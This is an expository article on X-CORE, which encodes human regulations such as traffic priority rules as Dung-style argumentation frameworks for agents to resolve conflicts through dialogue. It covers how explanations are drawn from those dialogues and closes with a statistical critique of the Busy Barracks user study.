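# Encoding Human Regulations as a Shared Culture for Artificial Agents Through Argumentation Dialogues

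## Rules, exceptions and arguments: the background

Argument-based encoding of regulations gives artificial agents the rules people already use to settle disputes. An encoder turns each rule, exception and priority into an argument and records which arguments defeat which. When two parties want the same thing, they exchange these arguments until one has no reply. The loser gives way, and the winning arguments remain available to explain the outcome.

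The disputes are mostly small, such as when two cars need the same junction, two boats need the same channel, or two passengers want the same seat. Machines could resolve such cases among themselves with a central scheduler or a private protocol, but a human driver cannot take part in either. Raymond, Gunes and Prorok (2019), in *Culture-Based Explainable Human-Agent Deconfliction*, therefore propose to put people and machines under the same set of rules, which they call a "culture", and to have each machine cite the rule that justifies its action. Agents built on large language models do not have this ability built in. Dignum and Dignum (2025), in *Agentifying Agentic AI*, compare such agents with three decades of earlier research on multi-agent systems and find that they have no model of norms and no argumentation.

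### Norms and their exceptions

A norm is a rule that obliges, forbids or permits an action, or that defines what counts as what (a constitutive norm). Drivers must stop at a red light (an obligation) and may not overtake across a solid line (a prohibition), but an ambulance driver on the way to an accident may cross on red (a permission). A constitutive norm might specify that a front wheel over the stop line counts as having crossed it. Machines need constitutive norms more than people do, because a camera supplies positions and colours, which the machine must translate into "crossed on red" before it can apply a prohibition.

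Norms can be legal, social or ethical, as Alcaraz notes in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), a thesis on learning agents that follow norms. Some norms are unwritten and rest only on a history of repeated dealings. Almost all norms have exceptions. Alcaraz distinguishes the reasons that make a norm irrelevant in some context from the reasons that make it relevant again, which amount to exceptions to the exception. A rule that holds unless an exception or a stronger rule applies is called defeasible. People who reason with such a rule draw provisional conclusions and, in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001), "reserve the right to retract them" when they learn more.

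Classical logic, the logic of mathematical proof, does not allow for that reservation. It is monotonic, meaning that if a set of premises Γ entails a conclusion φ, then Γ together with any further premises Δ also entails φ. *Non-monotonic inference* (2005) explains that this is because the truth of the original premises guarantees the truth of the conclusion. For example, the premises "whoever crosses on red must give way" and "vehicle B crossed on red" entail that B must give way. If we add that B is an emergency vehicle and that emergency vehicles need not give way, the premises still entail that B must give way, but they also entail that it need not. They are now inconsistent, and classical logic lets one derive any conclusion from inconsistent premises.

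A drafter can write the exception into the rule: whoever crosses on red *and is not an emergency vehicle* must give way. But then nobody can apply the rule to B without first proving that B is not an emergency vehicle, and the drafter must rewrite the rule for every new exception. Rizaldi and Althoff formalised particular traffic rules with automated theorem proving. Raymond and colleagues consider that work rigorous but limited to the rules it covers.

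### Dung's argumentation frameworks

The usual tool for defeasible rules is a graph. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, took his cue from an old saying, that the one who has the last word laughs best, and asked when an argument can survive every objection to it. His answer uses very little material. An argumentation framework is a pair AF = (A, R), where A is a set of arguments and R ⊆ A × A is a set of attacks; if (a, b) is in R, then a attacks b. What an argument looks like on the inside plays no part. For any set S of arguments from A, Dung defines the following:

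- S is *conflict-free* if no argument in S attacks an argument in S.
- An argument a is *acceptable* with respect to S if, for every argument b that attacks a, some argument in S attacks b.
- S is *admissible* if it is conflict-free and each of its members is acceptable with respect to S.
- A *preferred extension* is a maximal admissible set, meaning that no larger admissible set contains it.
- The *grounded extension* is the least fixed point of the function F(S) = {a ∈ A : a is acceptable with respect to S}.

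To find the grounded extension of a finite framework, start with the empty set ∅ and apply F repeatedly until nothing changes. The first application gives F(∅), the set of arguments that have no attackers. The second adds the arguments that those defend, and so on. Every framework has exactly one grounded extension, which may be empty, and at least one preferred extension.

A case from Raymond and colleagues shows the machinery at work. One vehicle enters a junction on green and is about to collide with vehicle B, which has run the red light. Most highway codes forbid crossing on red but exempt emergency vehicles. Suppose, further, that the exemption covers only vehicles on a call. Three arguments can then come up:

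- *red*: B crossed on red, so B must give way.
- *emergency*: B is an emergency vehicle, so the red-light rule does not bind it.
- *no-call*: B was not on a call, so the exemption does not cover it.

The facts arrive one at a time, and each brings its argument and its attack into the framework.

| New fact | Attacks so far | Applying F from ∅ | Grounded extension | Must B give way? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
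| B crossed on red | none | {red} | {red} | Yes |
| B is an emergency vehicle | emergency → red | {emergency} | {emergency} | Not on this ground |
| B was not on a call | emergency → red, no-call → emergency | {no-call}, then {no-call, red} | {no-call, red} | Yes |

In the last row, F(∅) contains only *no-call*, the one argument without an attacker. *Emergency* attacks *red*, but *no-call* attacks *emergency*, so the second application of F adds *red*, and the third changes nothing. The preferred test gives the same result. {red} is not admissible because it contains no argument that attacks *emergency*, and {emergency} is not admissible because it contains none that attacks *no-call*. This leaves {no-call, red} as the only maximal admissible set.

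The conclusion that B must give way appears, disappears and returns, although nobody disputes that B crossed on red. The second argument attacks only the step from that fact to the duty to give way. A retrospective on Dung's paper 25 years later, also titled *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, uses the established term "undercutting" for this type of attack and "rebutting" for attacks that support a contrary conclusion. It also distinguishes acceptance from belief, since a person may have to accept a supreme court's decision without believing it. B can likewise give way by accepting the conclusion that it must, without believing it.

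The calculation does not test whether B really is an ambulance or whether the exemption should override the rule. The person who draws the graph decides the second question by choosing the direction of an arrow. If *red* and *emergency* attacked each other, the second row would have no grounded answer. Dung discusses this pattern as the Nixon diamond. Nixon was a Republican and therefore not a pacifist, but he was also a Quaker and therefore a pacifist. The two arguments attack each other, so the grounded extension is empty and there are two preferred extensions, one for each view of Nixon.

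The same pattern arises when two cars reach an unmarked junction and each driver claims to have been there first. Under the grounded test, neither claim is accepted and both cars wait. Under the preferred test, each driver has a defensible position in which to go first, which is worse. A rule of priority to the right breaks the tie by giving one claim an attacker that the other lacks. The rule fails if four cars arrive together from four sides, because each claim then has an attacker to its right and the attacks form a cycle. The grounded extension is again empty, and there are two preferred extensions, each containing the claims of two cars facing each other. Both are sensible ways to clear the junction, but the framework gives no reason to pick one over the other.

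Dung proves that if a framework has no infinite sequence of arguments in which each attacks the one before, then it has a single extension, and the grounded and preferred tests agree on it. This is because an argument that the grounded test left undecided would need an undecided attacker, which would need another, without end. In a finite framework, such a sequence can only arise from a cycle. The red-light case has no cycles, so the choice of test makes no difference to it. The practical advice for someone encoding rules is to look for cycles first and check whether the written rules contain a priority that would break each one.

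### From a static test to an exchange of moves

Computing an extension requires the whole graph. Two drivers at a junction don't have it, because each knows only some of the facts and argues for one side. In a dialogue game, they take turns making arguments instead of computing an extension. Jakobovits and Vermeir (1999), in *Dialectic semantics for argumentation frameworks*, set out the formal version that Raymond and colleagues adapt. A proponent opens with the argument in dispute. The players alternate, each move must attack the adversary's last move, and no player may make the same move twice. A legal-move function determines which arguments a player may still use, given the dialogue so far. A player wins by making a move to which there is no legal reply.

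The red-light case takes three moves. The driver on green, as proponent, opens with *red*. B replies with *emergency*. The proponent answers with *no-call*, and B has no further reply. If B was on a call, the proponent cannot truthfully make the third move, and B wins after two moves.

However, winning a single dispute does not prove that the proponent is right. Suppose that a police officer had waved B through, and that this also defeats *red*. The grounded extension now excludes *red*, because nothing attacks the argument about the officer. Yet if B replies with *emergency* instead of citing the officer, the proponent answers with *no-call* and wins. Modgil and Caminada (2009), in *Proof Theories and Algorithms for Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*, therefore let players return to an earlier point and try another line. The proponent then needs a winning strategy, a plan with at least one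 good answer to every attack the opponent could raise at any stage.

With the right ban on repetition, such a game matches one of Dung's tests exactly. To test for membership of the grounded extension, the game lets the opponent reuse an argument within a dispute but not the proponent. Modgil and Caminada state the theorem that, in a finite framework, the proponent has a winning strategy for an argument if and only if that argument belongs to the grounded extension. A game for membership of at least one preferred extension instead bans the opponent from repeating arguments and the proponent from using arguments that conflict with one another.

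These details can change who wins when the attacks run in a circle. The legal-move function that Raymond and colleagues adopt excludes arguments that attack themselves and any argument that an earlier move in the dialogue already attacks. When the two drivers both claim to have arrived first, whoever speaks first wins at once, because the only possible reply is the rival claim, which the opening move already attacks. In the grounded game, with the same facts and rules of the road, the opener loses. The opponent answers with the rival claim, and the only counter to that is the opener's own claim, which the opener may not use again.

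A few lines of code can find the grounded extension directly, and Modgil and Caminada advise programmers to write the computation as an ordinary recursive procedure and keep the dialogue game for teaching. Dialogue can also help users understand a result, as Caminada explains in *Argumentation Semantics as Formal Discussion*. A doctor who asks why a system recommends a certain medicine will learn nothing useful from being told that the argument lies in the minimal fixpoint of a monotonic function. The doctor would rather object that the patient is diabetic and hear that, according to recent studies, the side effects are minor. For such a discussion to reflect the formal result, the system must be able to win it exactly when the argument passes the formal test. Caminada also warns that games which lay out every line of dispute as a tree can grow exponentially. When the parties are separate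 vehicles, they also need some form of exchange to bring together facts held in different places.

### Reading off an explanation

A completed exchange contains reasons, but often more than a listener wants. Fan and Toni (2015) observe in *On Computing Explanations in Argumentation* that Dung's tests identify good sets of arguments but are less useful for explaining why a particular argument is good. Membership of a good set is a poor explanation, partly because such sets can include irrelevant arguments. For example, if we add the argument that it was raining to the red-light case, with no attacks to or from it, it enters the grounded extension alongside *no-call* and *red*, though it has nothing to do with who gives way.

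Fan and Toni exclude such irrelevant arguments by tracing defence through the graph. One argument defends another if the two are identical, if the first attacks an attacker of the second, or if a chain of such steps connects them. An explanation of an argument is an admissible set that contains the argument and whose members all defend it. Once all the facts are included, the explanation of *red* is {red, no-call}. B must give way because B crossed on red and was not on a call, and the rain is not part of the explanation.

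When several explanations exist, one has to choose among them. In Fan and Toni's example, an agent picks student accommodation in London over two hotels, the John Howard and the Ritz. The John Howard is not quiet, the Ritz is fully booked, and neither is cheap. "Neither is cheap" rules out both hotels and is the shortest explanation, which they call minimal. "The John Howard is not quiet and the Ritz is fully booked" is longer but compact, because neither half can be dropped. The verbose explanation gives all the reasons. A driver with two seconds to react presumably wants the minimal explanation, while an insurer reviewing the case a month later may want the verbose one.

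Under this definition, an argument that belongs to no admissible set has no explanation. So when B has shown that it is an emergency vehicle but nobody has mentioned the call, the other driver can get an explanation of *emergency* but not of why *red* failed. *Necessary and Sufficient Explanations in Abstract Argumentation* (Borg and Bex, 2020) covers both cases by examining which arguments are necessary or sufficient for accepting an argument, and which for not accepting it.

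Dung's decision to ignore the internal structure of arguments also makes outcomes harder to explain. *Dialogue-based Explanations for Logical Reasoning using Structured Argumentation* (2025) objects that dispute trees containing only arguments and attacks do not let a reader follow the inference steps. "B was not on a call" settles the dispute at the junction, but a driver who wants to know why a call should matter has to consult the wording of the exemption, which the graph does not contain.

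## The 2020 architecture: from a written rule list to a shared culture

The graph for the red-light case records that *no-call* defeats *emergency*, but it doesn't show whether a particular vehicle may use either argument. Raymond and colleagues addressed this in X-CORE ("explainable conflict resolution"), an architecture they presented at a conference on multi-agent systems in 2020. Each argument in X-CORE comes with a small program that tests whether a given agent may use it in the current situation.

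"Encoding Human Regulations as a Shared Culture for Artificial Agents Through Argumentation Dialogues" aims for a direct mapping from a rule list that people can read to a graph that agents can argue over. It does not treat making a machine follow rules as difficult in itself.

### Rules as arguments with tests

An encoder works in two phases. She first turns each rule into an argument and writes a test for it. She then draws the attacks, which carry the priorities: if one rule overrides another, its argument attacks the other's. Raymond and colleagues define the parts as follows:

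- A *motion* is an argument with which a proponent requests a contested resource from an opponent, such as "I have right of way". (The 2020 paper calls it a "proposition".)
- A *culture* is a triple C = (A, R, K), where A is a set of arguments, R ⊆ A × A is a set of attacks, and K ⊆ A is the set of motions. K has at least one member, and all agents in the system share C.
- The *verifier function* of an argument α is a function f_α that takes a player c and a context z and returns True or False.
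- An argument α is *demonstrably true* by player c if f_α(c, z) = True.

The verifier of a motion always returns True, since anyone may ask for right of way. Every other argument needs a test that a computer can finish in a finite number of steps. Raymond and colleagues add that an encoder can grade arguments by how much computation their tests need, for example by marking those that a program can check in polynomial time. This matters when two vehicles are a second apart and have little time to run tests.

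In the red-light case, arguments joined the graph one at a time as the facts came out. A culture instead holds every argument from the start, including many that are irrelevant to most disputes, and the verifiers pick out the ones that apply. A follow-up study, *Agree to Disagree* (Raymond, Malencia and colleagues, 2021), describes a culture as a template for generating a separate argumentation framework in each situation.

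### How a dispute runs

Two agents in conflict play a dialogue game of the kind Jakobovits and Vermeir defined. X-CORE also requires the proponent to open with a motion and both players to use only arguments they can verify.

Strictly, a move consists of a player and a *position*, which is a conflict-free set of arguments. In a single-argument dialogue every position has one member, and in a multiple-argument dialogue it can have several. One position attacks another if any member of the first attacks any member of the second. After the positions Y₀, …, Yᵢ, the legal positions are

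φ(Y₀, …, Yᵢ) = P \ ({X : X attacks X} ∪ Y₀⁺ ∪ … ∪ Yᵢ⁺),

where P is the set of all positions and Y⁺ is the set of positions that Y attacks. The formula extends to positions the ban on arguments that attack themselves or that an earlier move already attacks. A move wins if no legal position attacks it. This formal definition leaves out the verifiers, but the surrounding text makes clear that only arguments the other agent can actually use count as replies. The winner takes the resource.

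The smallest example in the paper has three arguments. The motion μ is "I have right of way", α is "I am an ambulance" and β is "I am a fire rescue truck". Both α and β attack μ. In one culture α also attacks β, and in another β attacks α instead:

- R₁ = {(α, μ), (β, μ), (α, β)}
- R₂ = {(α, μ), (β, μ), (β, α)}

Suppose a fire engine opens with μ and an ambulance replies with α. Under R₁ the fire engine has no answer and waits, while under R₂ it answers with β and goes first. Each culture gives the same winner if the ambulance opens instead. The two cultures have the same arguments and verifiers, so a town that wants to move fire engines ahead of ambulances can do so by reversing one arrow, without changing the code.

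Raymond and colleagues don't consider the case of two ambulances. By their definitions, whichever ambulance opens the dialogue loses under R₁, because the other replies with α and nothing attacks α. With two ordinary cars, whichever opens wins, because neither can verify α or β. The definitions don't specify who opens, so an encoder who wants a predictable answer in such cases has to add a rule for them.

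### Rank and task

Comparisons avoid the trouble with the two ambulances, because two agents cannot both outrank each other. Raymond and colleagues use comparisons in the rulesets for the computer game on which they ran their user study. The simplest of these has two rules:

(a) The agent with the higher rank goes first.
(b) An agent that is on a task ("tasked") goes before one that is not, whatever their ranks.

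Each agent has a number for its rank and a yes or no for "tasked". If c is the player and c̄ its adversary, the two verifiers are

f_a(c, c̄) = True if rank(c) > rank(c̄), and False otherwise;

f_b(c, c̄) = True if tasked(c) = yes and tasked(c̄) = no, and False otherwise.

The culture has A = {μ, a, b}, K = {μ} and R = {(a, μ), (b, μ), (b, a)}. The attack (b, a) encodes the words "whatever their ranks" in rule (b).

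Dung's frameworks have links for attack but not for support, so rules a and b attack the motion even though both give reasons for having right of way. My higher rank is represented as an objection to your request.

Now let q₁ have rank 2 and be tasked, and let q₂ have rank 4 and not be tasked. The verifiers return the following values:

| Verifier | For q₁ (rank 2, tasked) | For q₂ (rank 4, not tasked) |
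|---|---|---|
| f_a: is my rank higher? | False | True |
| f_b: am I tasked and the other not? | True | False |

If q₁ opens with μ, q₂ can reply only with a, the argument that its rank is higher. This reply is legal and attacks μ. q₁ then answers with b, which attacks a. The culture contains no argument that attacks b, so q₁ wins in three moves. If q₂ opens, q₁ replies immediately with b. q₂ can verify only a, which attacks μ but not b, so q₁ wins in two moves. In both cases the tasked agent goes first, as rule (b) requires.

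If q₂ were also tasked, neither agent could verify b, and rank would decide the outcome. If their ranks were also equal, whichever agent opened the dialogue would win, as with the two ordinary cars.

Applying Dung's grounded test directly to this graph gives a different result from the dialogue. When q₁ opens, the arguments in play are μ, a and b. Nothing attacks b, and b attacks both of the others, so the grounded extension is {b} and the motion fails, even though q₁ has just won the dispute. The graph does not record which player makes each argument, so q₁'s reason counts against its own request. This cannot happen in the dialogue, because a player attacks only the adversary's moves. Raymond and colleagues fixed the problem in 2021 by giving each player its own copy of each argument and allowing attacks only between adversaries. Then b defends μ against a, and the test gives the same result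 as the dialogue.

### Explanations from the history of a dispute

X-CORE lets agents choose freely among the moves they can verify. Raymond and colleagues justify this by noting that nobody can program a human participant to argue in a fixed way. The explanation therefore has to come after the dialogue, from the moves the two sides made.

Let D be the set of moves in a finished dialogue and d the last move. The winning moves W are the moves made by the player who moved last, and the losing moves are L = D \ W. An explanation is any subset of D that contains d. It is *plain* if it contains only winning moves and *contrastive* if it contains at least one losing move. An *n-reason* explanation has exactly n members. A dialogue of k moves has 2^(k−1) explanations, since each of the other k−1 moves can be included or left out.

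For q₁ and q₂ this gives:

| | q₁ opens | q₂ opens |
|---|---|---|
| Moves in order | μ, a, b | μ, b |
| Winning moves | μ, b | b |
| Losing moves | a | μ |
| Plain explanations | {b}, {μ, b} | {b} |
| Contrastive explanations | {a, b}, {μ, a, b} | {μ, b} |

The most useful of these is {a, b}, which means that q₁ goes first because it is tasked and q₂ is not, even though q₂ has the higher rank. This is a 2-reason contrastive explanation, the type that Raymond and colleagues showed as hints in their user study. They decided against printing every move because it was too unwieldy.

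X-CORE adapts Fan and Toni's definitions but drops the requirement that an explanation be admissible. Their definitions would exclude {a, b} because b attacks a, which makes the set inadmissible. Without that requirement, X-CORE can explain why a losing argument failed.

Because the explanation relies on the history, it depends on which agent speaks first. When q₂ opens, nobody mentions rank, and the only contrast available is between q₁'s reason and q₂'s bare request. Someone in q₂ who wonders why rank 4 did not count gets an answer only if the other vehicle spoke first. The explanation is even less informative if both agents are untasked and the one with the higher rank opens. The other has no reply, so the dialogue ends after one move, and the only explanation is "I have right of way", which leaves out the rule that decided the matter.

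Searching the culture for relevant arguments that the players did not use could repair this, but the explanations would then no longer report what the parties exchanged. How much to include also depends on who will use the explanation. *Explanations for Autonomous Agents*, a 2022 Cambridge thesis that takes up the architecture, concludes that designers should consider how explanations are consumed as well as how they are generated, and includes machines among the consumers.

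### A good argument that nobody can raise

The example of the police officer waving vehicle B through the red light showed that a proponent can win one dispute without being right. X-CORE's rules also allow this. The derivation below uses only the 2020 paper's definitions but does not appear in the paper.

A single-lane bridge has three rules. Buses go first, vehicles already on the bridge go first, and the priority for buses does not cover a bus that is out of service. The motion μ is again "I have right of way". The other arguments are

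- a: "I am a bus";
- b: "I am already on the bridge";
- c: "You are out of service".

Both a and b attack μ, and c attacks only a, so R = {(a, μ), (b, μ), (c, a)}. A car reaches one end while an out-of-service bus is halfway across. The bus can verify a and b, and the car can verify c.

The car opens with μ. If the bus replies with b, the car has no answer and waits. If the bus replies with a, the car answers with c and wins, because nothing attacks c. The car then drives onto the bridge towards the oncoming bus. The bus's presence on the bridge still defeats the car's claim, but the bus can no longer bring it up, because its next move would have to attack c and b attacks only μ.

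Dung's tests give the correct result here. Neither b nor c has an attacker, and c defeats a, so the grounded extension is {b, c}, which excludes the motion. The preferred test gives the same result because the graph has no cycles. In the game that Raymond and colleagues built, agents choose at random among the arguments they can verify. If the bus chose with equal probability, the car would wrongly win half the time.

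The car also wins in a multiple-argument dialogue, where the bus can play {a, b} in one move. One position attacks another if any member attacks any member, so {c} attacks {a, b} through a, and nothing attacks {c}. The bus would have won if it had left out the true argument a. It would also win if a reply had to attack every member of a position, but that rule would be wrong for the car's side. A proponent's position may contain several arguments because each answers a different objection, and then losing one of them should be enough to defeat the motion.

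The rank-and-task culture avoids the problem because it meets three conditions that encoders can check: the rules form a single ranking, each rule attacks the motion and every rule below it, and no rule is ever available to both agents at once. The agent that can verify the highest-ranked rule can then use it to answer anything the other agent cites, and the other agent has no reply. That agent wins no matter who opens or how carelessly both choose their moves. This reconciles the 2020 paper's remarks that agents choose moves at random and that they always play optimally. For the rulesets of four and nine rules that Raymond and colleagues also built, the second remark holds only if the attacks leave no such gap.

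The bridge example fails the check because c is an exception to one rule and doesn't affect the other. Most exceptions in written law are like this. For example, the red-light rule exempts ambulances, but that exemption doesn't determine who goes first on a bridge.

In 2021 Raymond and colleagues ran simulations comparing the results of dialogues with those of a full test, which upholds a motion only if every argument against it fails. Their randomly generated cultures had 50 arguments and about 400 attacks, whereas a complete ranking would have 1,225. Even when agents could disclose as much as they needed, the dialogues did not produce fully the same order of precedence as the test. Raymond and colleagues attribute the remaining difference mainly to their choice of this test as the standard, but its size also depended on how agents chose their arguments.

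It was smallest for agents that always played the available argument with the fewest attackers. This policy would save the bus, since b has no attackers and a has one. It is only a rule of thumb, because it counts every attacker in the culture, including those the adversary cannot verify. An agent may therefore play an argument with one attacker that the adversary can use instead of an argument with two attackers that the adversary cannot use.

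### Letting players go back

A more thorough remedy is to let players return to earlier moves. Prakken (2005), in *Coherence and Flexibility in Dialogue Games for Argumentation*, sorts dialogue protocols by how much freedom they give the players. X-CORE is among the strictest, where each turn is one move and each move gets one immediate reply. Prakken gives an example of a conversation that such protocols forbid. Paul says his car is safe because it has an airbag. Olga objects that newspapers have reported airbags going off without cause, and Paul replies that newspapers are unreliable on technical matters. Olga then drops the airbag objection and says the car is still unsafe because its top speed is very high. In X-CORE she would have lost after Paul's reply about newspapers, because her new point doesn't answer it.

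Prakken accepts that a strict protocol may be best where time and resources are short, because it stops the parties from wasting them. This arguably applies to two drivers negotiating at a junction, but it doesn't apply to two machines that know everything about each other, because either machine could run all the verifiers and compute the correct outcome without exchanging any arguments.

Allowing players to go back protects both sides. Modgil and Caminada describe a six-move dispute that the opponent has won. The proponent may then return to either of the opponent's two earlier moves and try a different answer. If that works, the opponent may go back and make a new attack on the opening argument. Under X-CORE's rules, a proponent who answers an objection with the weaker of two good replies can lose a resource it should have had, as the bus did.

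Caminada's *A Discussion Game for Grounded Semantics* describes a version that needs only one game. With each move, the proponent asserts that an argument has to hold. The opponent can suggest that an attacker may hold, retract that suggestion, or concede one of the proponent's arguments. The opponent concedes an argument only after retracting every attacker, and the proponent wins only if the opponent concedes the argument that opened the game. In the bridge case, the car asserts μ, the bus suggests a, and the car asserts c. The bus concedes c, which has no attackers, and retracts a. It does not have to concede μ while b is outstanding, so it raises b. The car has no answer and loses, even though the bus began with the wrong argument.

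Caminada proves that if the proponent wins such a game for an argument, that argument belongs to the grounded extension. Losing a game doesn't prove that the argument is outside the extension, since the proponent may have played badly. But for every argument in the grounded extension, the proponent has a strategy that wins whatever the opponent does, and the number of moves it takes grows only in proportion to the number of arguments the game has to settle.

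Adopting this game would mean redefining X-CORE's explanations. The bus made two arguments, a and b, and won, so both count as winning moves. A plain explanation could then give "I am a bus" as a reason, although the bus had to retract that argument. The new definition would have to exclude arguments retracted by the side that made them.

### What the architecture assumes

Raymond and colleagues require every agent to accept the same culture. A fire crew that thinks it should outrank ambulances has no move to argue this, because the encoder settles the attacks between arguments before any dispute begins. In the 2021 study, they assume only that a shared standard exists and take no position on whether it is correct.

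The agents also need full information, because an agent must know the other's rank as well as its own to evaluate f_a. In 2021, Raymond and colleagues listed this as one of two important assumptions in the earlier design. The other is that a dialogue can go on until one side runs out of arguments. They expect real applications to meet these conditions rather infrequently, and they go on to study agents that keep some facts private.

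An argument counts as "demonstrably true" if one agent's check succeeds against that agent's own knowledge, and the 2020 paper acknowledges that the agent may be mistaken. Suppose that neither q₁ nor q₂ is tasked, and that q₁ has an outdated record in which q₂'s rank is 1. When q₂ opens, q₁ replies that its own rank is higher, and its verifier returns True. q₂ actually has the higher rank, but q₁'s false claim wins because a does not attack a, so q₂ cannot counter with its own rank, and the culture contains no argument that the other agent's facts are wrong. An encoder could add such an argument, but would then have to decide whose data prevail when both agents insist they are right.

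### Changing one rule at a time

Raymond and colleagues suggest that implementing each rule separately could be easier than writing one policy that imitates a complicated set of regulations, especially when the regulations are written as text. Designers could then change the agents' behaviour by adding or removing individual arguments or by changing the attacks between them. Raymond and colleagues present this as an expectation and leave real rulesets to later work.

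The rank-and-task example supports them for removal. If the encoder deletes b and its two attacks, rank alone decides, and f_a works as before. Adding a rule takes more care. The encoder can write the new rule's verifier without looking at the others, but has to compare the rule's priority with that of every existing rule. Two rules need one comparison, four need six and nine need 36, and a tenth would add nine more.

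If the encoder misses a comparison between two rules, the winner of a dialogue can depend on which vehicle speaks first. Suppose she adds a rule d, that a vehicle carrying a sick passenger goes first, and intends it to override every other rule. She draws attacks from d to μ and to a but forgets the one to b. Two vehicles of equal rank then meet, one tasked and the other carrying a sick passenger. If the tasked vehicle opens, the other replies with d and wins. If the vehicle with the passenger opens, the tasked one replies with b and wins, because d does not attack b. Neither exchange contains any sign of an error. Adding the missing attack would let the sick passenger go first in both cases. A program could look for such gaps by listing every pair of rules with no attack between them, so that the encoder can confirm whether she intended each one.

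Wrong verifiers are harder to detect because no pattern in the graph reveals them. All deliberation in X-CORE depends on these functions, and a person has to write each one. The limitation that Raymond and colleagues saw in Rizaldi and Althoff's work therefore partly applies to their own. The dialogue game and explanation types can be reused, but each new ruleset needs its own verifiers, so someone encoding the traffic code in X-CORE would face much of the same manual work.

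Rank and task are easy to encode here because the game supplies both as data. A vehicle on a road would have to work out from its sensors and records whether another vehicle is on a task, and the encoder would have to decide what "tasked" covers. For example, the encoder would have to decide whether an ambulance returning to its station is tasked, and the 2020 verifier accepts only a yes or a no. A year later, Raymond and colleagues wrote a culture for speedboats that gives the property three values, with "returning" ranked between "at ease" and "tasked". Both encodings are reasonable readings of "tasked", and X-CORE has no procedure for choosing between them. Open-textured legal terms, such as "dangerous" or "reasonable", require many more such choices.

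## The Busy Barracks experiment: when do rule-based explanations help people?

Raymond and colleagues built a computer game called Busy Barracks on top of X-CORE to test whether rule-based explanations help people, and tried it on 35 students and staff at their university. They predicted that explanations would help players more as the rules grew more complex. Players with nine rules gained much more from explanations than players with two, who scored better without them. But the study measured how well people played, and its design does not establish how well they understood the rules.

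### The game and its hints

The player steers a military official across a grid towards a goal, while eight agents cross the same grid to their own destinations. Everyone moves at the same time. Two characters collide if they enter the same cell together or try to swap cells. The player can see each agent's destination, planned path and properties, such as its rank. A sheet of paper lists the rules that determine who has right of way.

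Agents with priority over the player hold their course and the others find another route, so the player has to predict what each agent will do. A player who wrongly goes ahead risks a collision. Wrongly giving way sends both the player and the agent on pointless detours, because the agent is programmed to act as if the player knows the rules. Four of the eight agents have priority over the player, so neither always going ahead nor always giving way works well.

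The score is the fuel left at the end. Players start with 50 units, and the penalties amount to

F = 50 − m − 5k − ⌊t/10⌋,

where m is the number of moves (waiting counts as one), k is the number of collisions and t is the time in seconds since the first move. One collision costs as much as 50 seconds of thought, so it usually pays to check the sheet when in doubt.

Each participant played one of three versions without knowing that the others existed. The easy version (11 players) used the rank-and-task culture, which has two rules about two properties. The medium version (12 players) had four rules about four properties, and the hard version (12 players) had nine rules about six. The map and the agents' behaviour were the same in all three, so players who were equally fast and made equally good decisions would get the same score whichever version they played.

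Each player played one round with hints and one without, and Raymond and colleagues alternated the order. Whenever the player's path conflicted with an agent's, X-CORE ran a hidden dialogue between the player's character and the agent, and the agent acted on the result. The hint was a 2-reason contrastive explanation from that dialogue, which gave the winning reason and a losing one. The round without hints still showed every property players needed to work out the answer from the sheet.

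### Gains with nine rules, losses with two

Raymond and colleagues subtracted each player's result without hints from their result with hints and compared these changes across the three groups. They used rank-based tests because the groups were small. The Kruskal-Wallis test checks whether at least one group differs from the others, and the Mann-Whitney test compares two groups at a time. The last column below is calculated from their Mann-Whitney results. It gives the share of the 132 possible pairings of an easy player with a hard player in which the hard player benefited more from hints, with ties counted as half.

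| Change with hints | All three groups | Easy against hard (one-sided) | Hard player benefited more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | H = 11.63, p = 0.003 | p = 0.0004 | 91% |
| Collisions | H = 9.83, p = 0.007 | p = 0.002 | 84% |
| Time | H = 3.61, p = 0.16 | p = 0.04 | 71% |
| Perceived challenge | H = 10.28, p = 0.005 | p = 0.001 | 88% |
| Affect (mood while playing) | H = 3.91, p = 0.14 | p = 0.03 | 73% |
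| Perceived competence | H = 4.98, p = 0.08 | p = 0.02 | 76% |

The last three rows come from a questionnaire that players filled in after each round. The medium group's score gains were smaller than the hard group's (p = 0.015) but were not significantly different from the easy group's (p = 0.147).

To test whether hints helped, Raymond and colleagues also compared scores from rounds with and without them. Players scored higher with hints under the hard rules (p = 0.019) but lower under the easy rules (p = 0.03). Part of the large gap between the easy and hard groups therefore comes from hints making players with the easy rules do worse.

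The interviews fit this pattern. Six of the 11 players in the easy group did not find the hints useful. Four players in the medium group said the same, while five used the hints to check an answer they had already worked out. In the hard group, nine of the 12 players called the hints very useful and relied mainly on them to decide what to do. Raymond and colleagues relate the three groups to Rosenfeld and Richardson's earlier classification of explanations as unhelpful, beneficial or critical, and propose that the complexity of the system helps determine which applies.

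It isn't clear why hints would hurt. A player can keep two rules in mind, so reading a hint takes time and attention but isn't needed to answer. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026), people working alongside a trained agent also did somewhat better without explanations (d = −0.51), although the difference was not significant (p = 0.136). Those without explanations reported about the same mental load as the others, so the paper attributes the tendency to explanations interrupting the flow of joint work. Interruption could also explain the result in the easy version, but neither result is strong enough to establish that explanations do harm.

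### How much the numbers can bear

Raymond and colleagues report 16 one-sided comparisons between pairs of groups or rounds. With that many tests, some p-values will probably fall below 0.05 by chance. The Bonferroni correction, a crude but safe remedy, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. Only the easy–hard differences in score, collisions and perceived challenge stay below 0.05 after this correction, at about 0.006, 0.03 and 0.02.

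The findings on time, affect and competence are weak even without the correction. In each case the overall test found no significant difference among the three groups, and researchers normally stop there. Raymond and colleagues still compared the easy and hard groups, and counted the results as support for their hypotheses. However, they had predicted the direction in advance, and the Kruskal-Wallis test doesn't take the order of the groups into account. A test for a trend across ordered groups would have suited the prediction better. The results for score, collisions and time are also not independent confirmations, because collisions and time both count towards the score.

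The paper reports U = 56.5 and p = 0.01 for the difference between the easy and hard groups on the four questions about the game itself, such as how often players consulted the rules. One of these figures looks like an error, because with groups of 11 and 12 players, that U corresponds to a p-value of about 0.28.

The finding that hints hurt easy players also needs caution. Its test treats the two rounds as if different people had played them, although each person played both. If good players tend to do well in both rounds, this makes a real difference harder to detect, so the effect could be stronger than it appears. However, the result goes against the general expectation that explanations help, so a two-sided test would be the natural choice, and it would have given a p-value of roughly 0.06.

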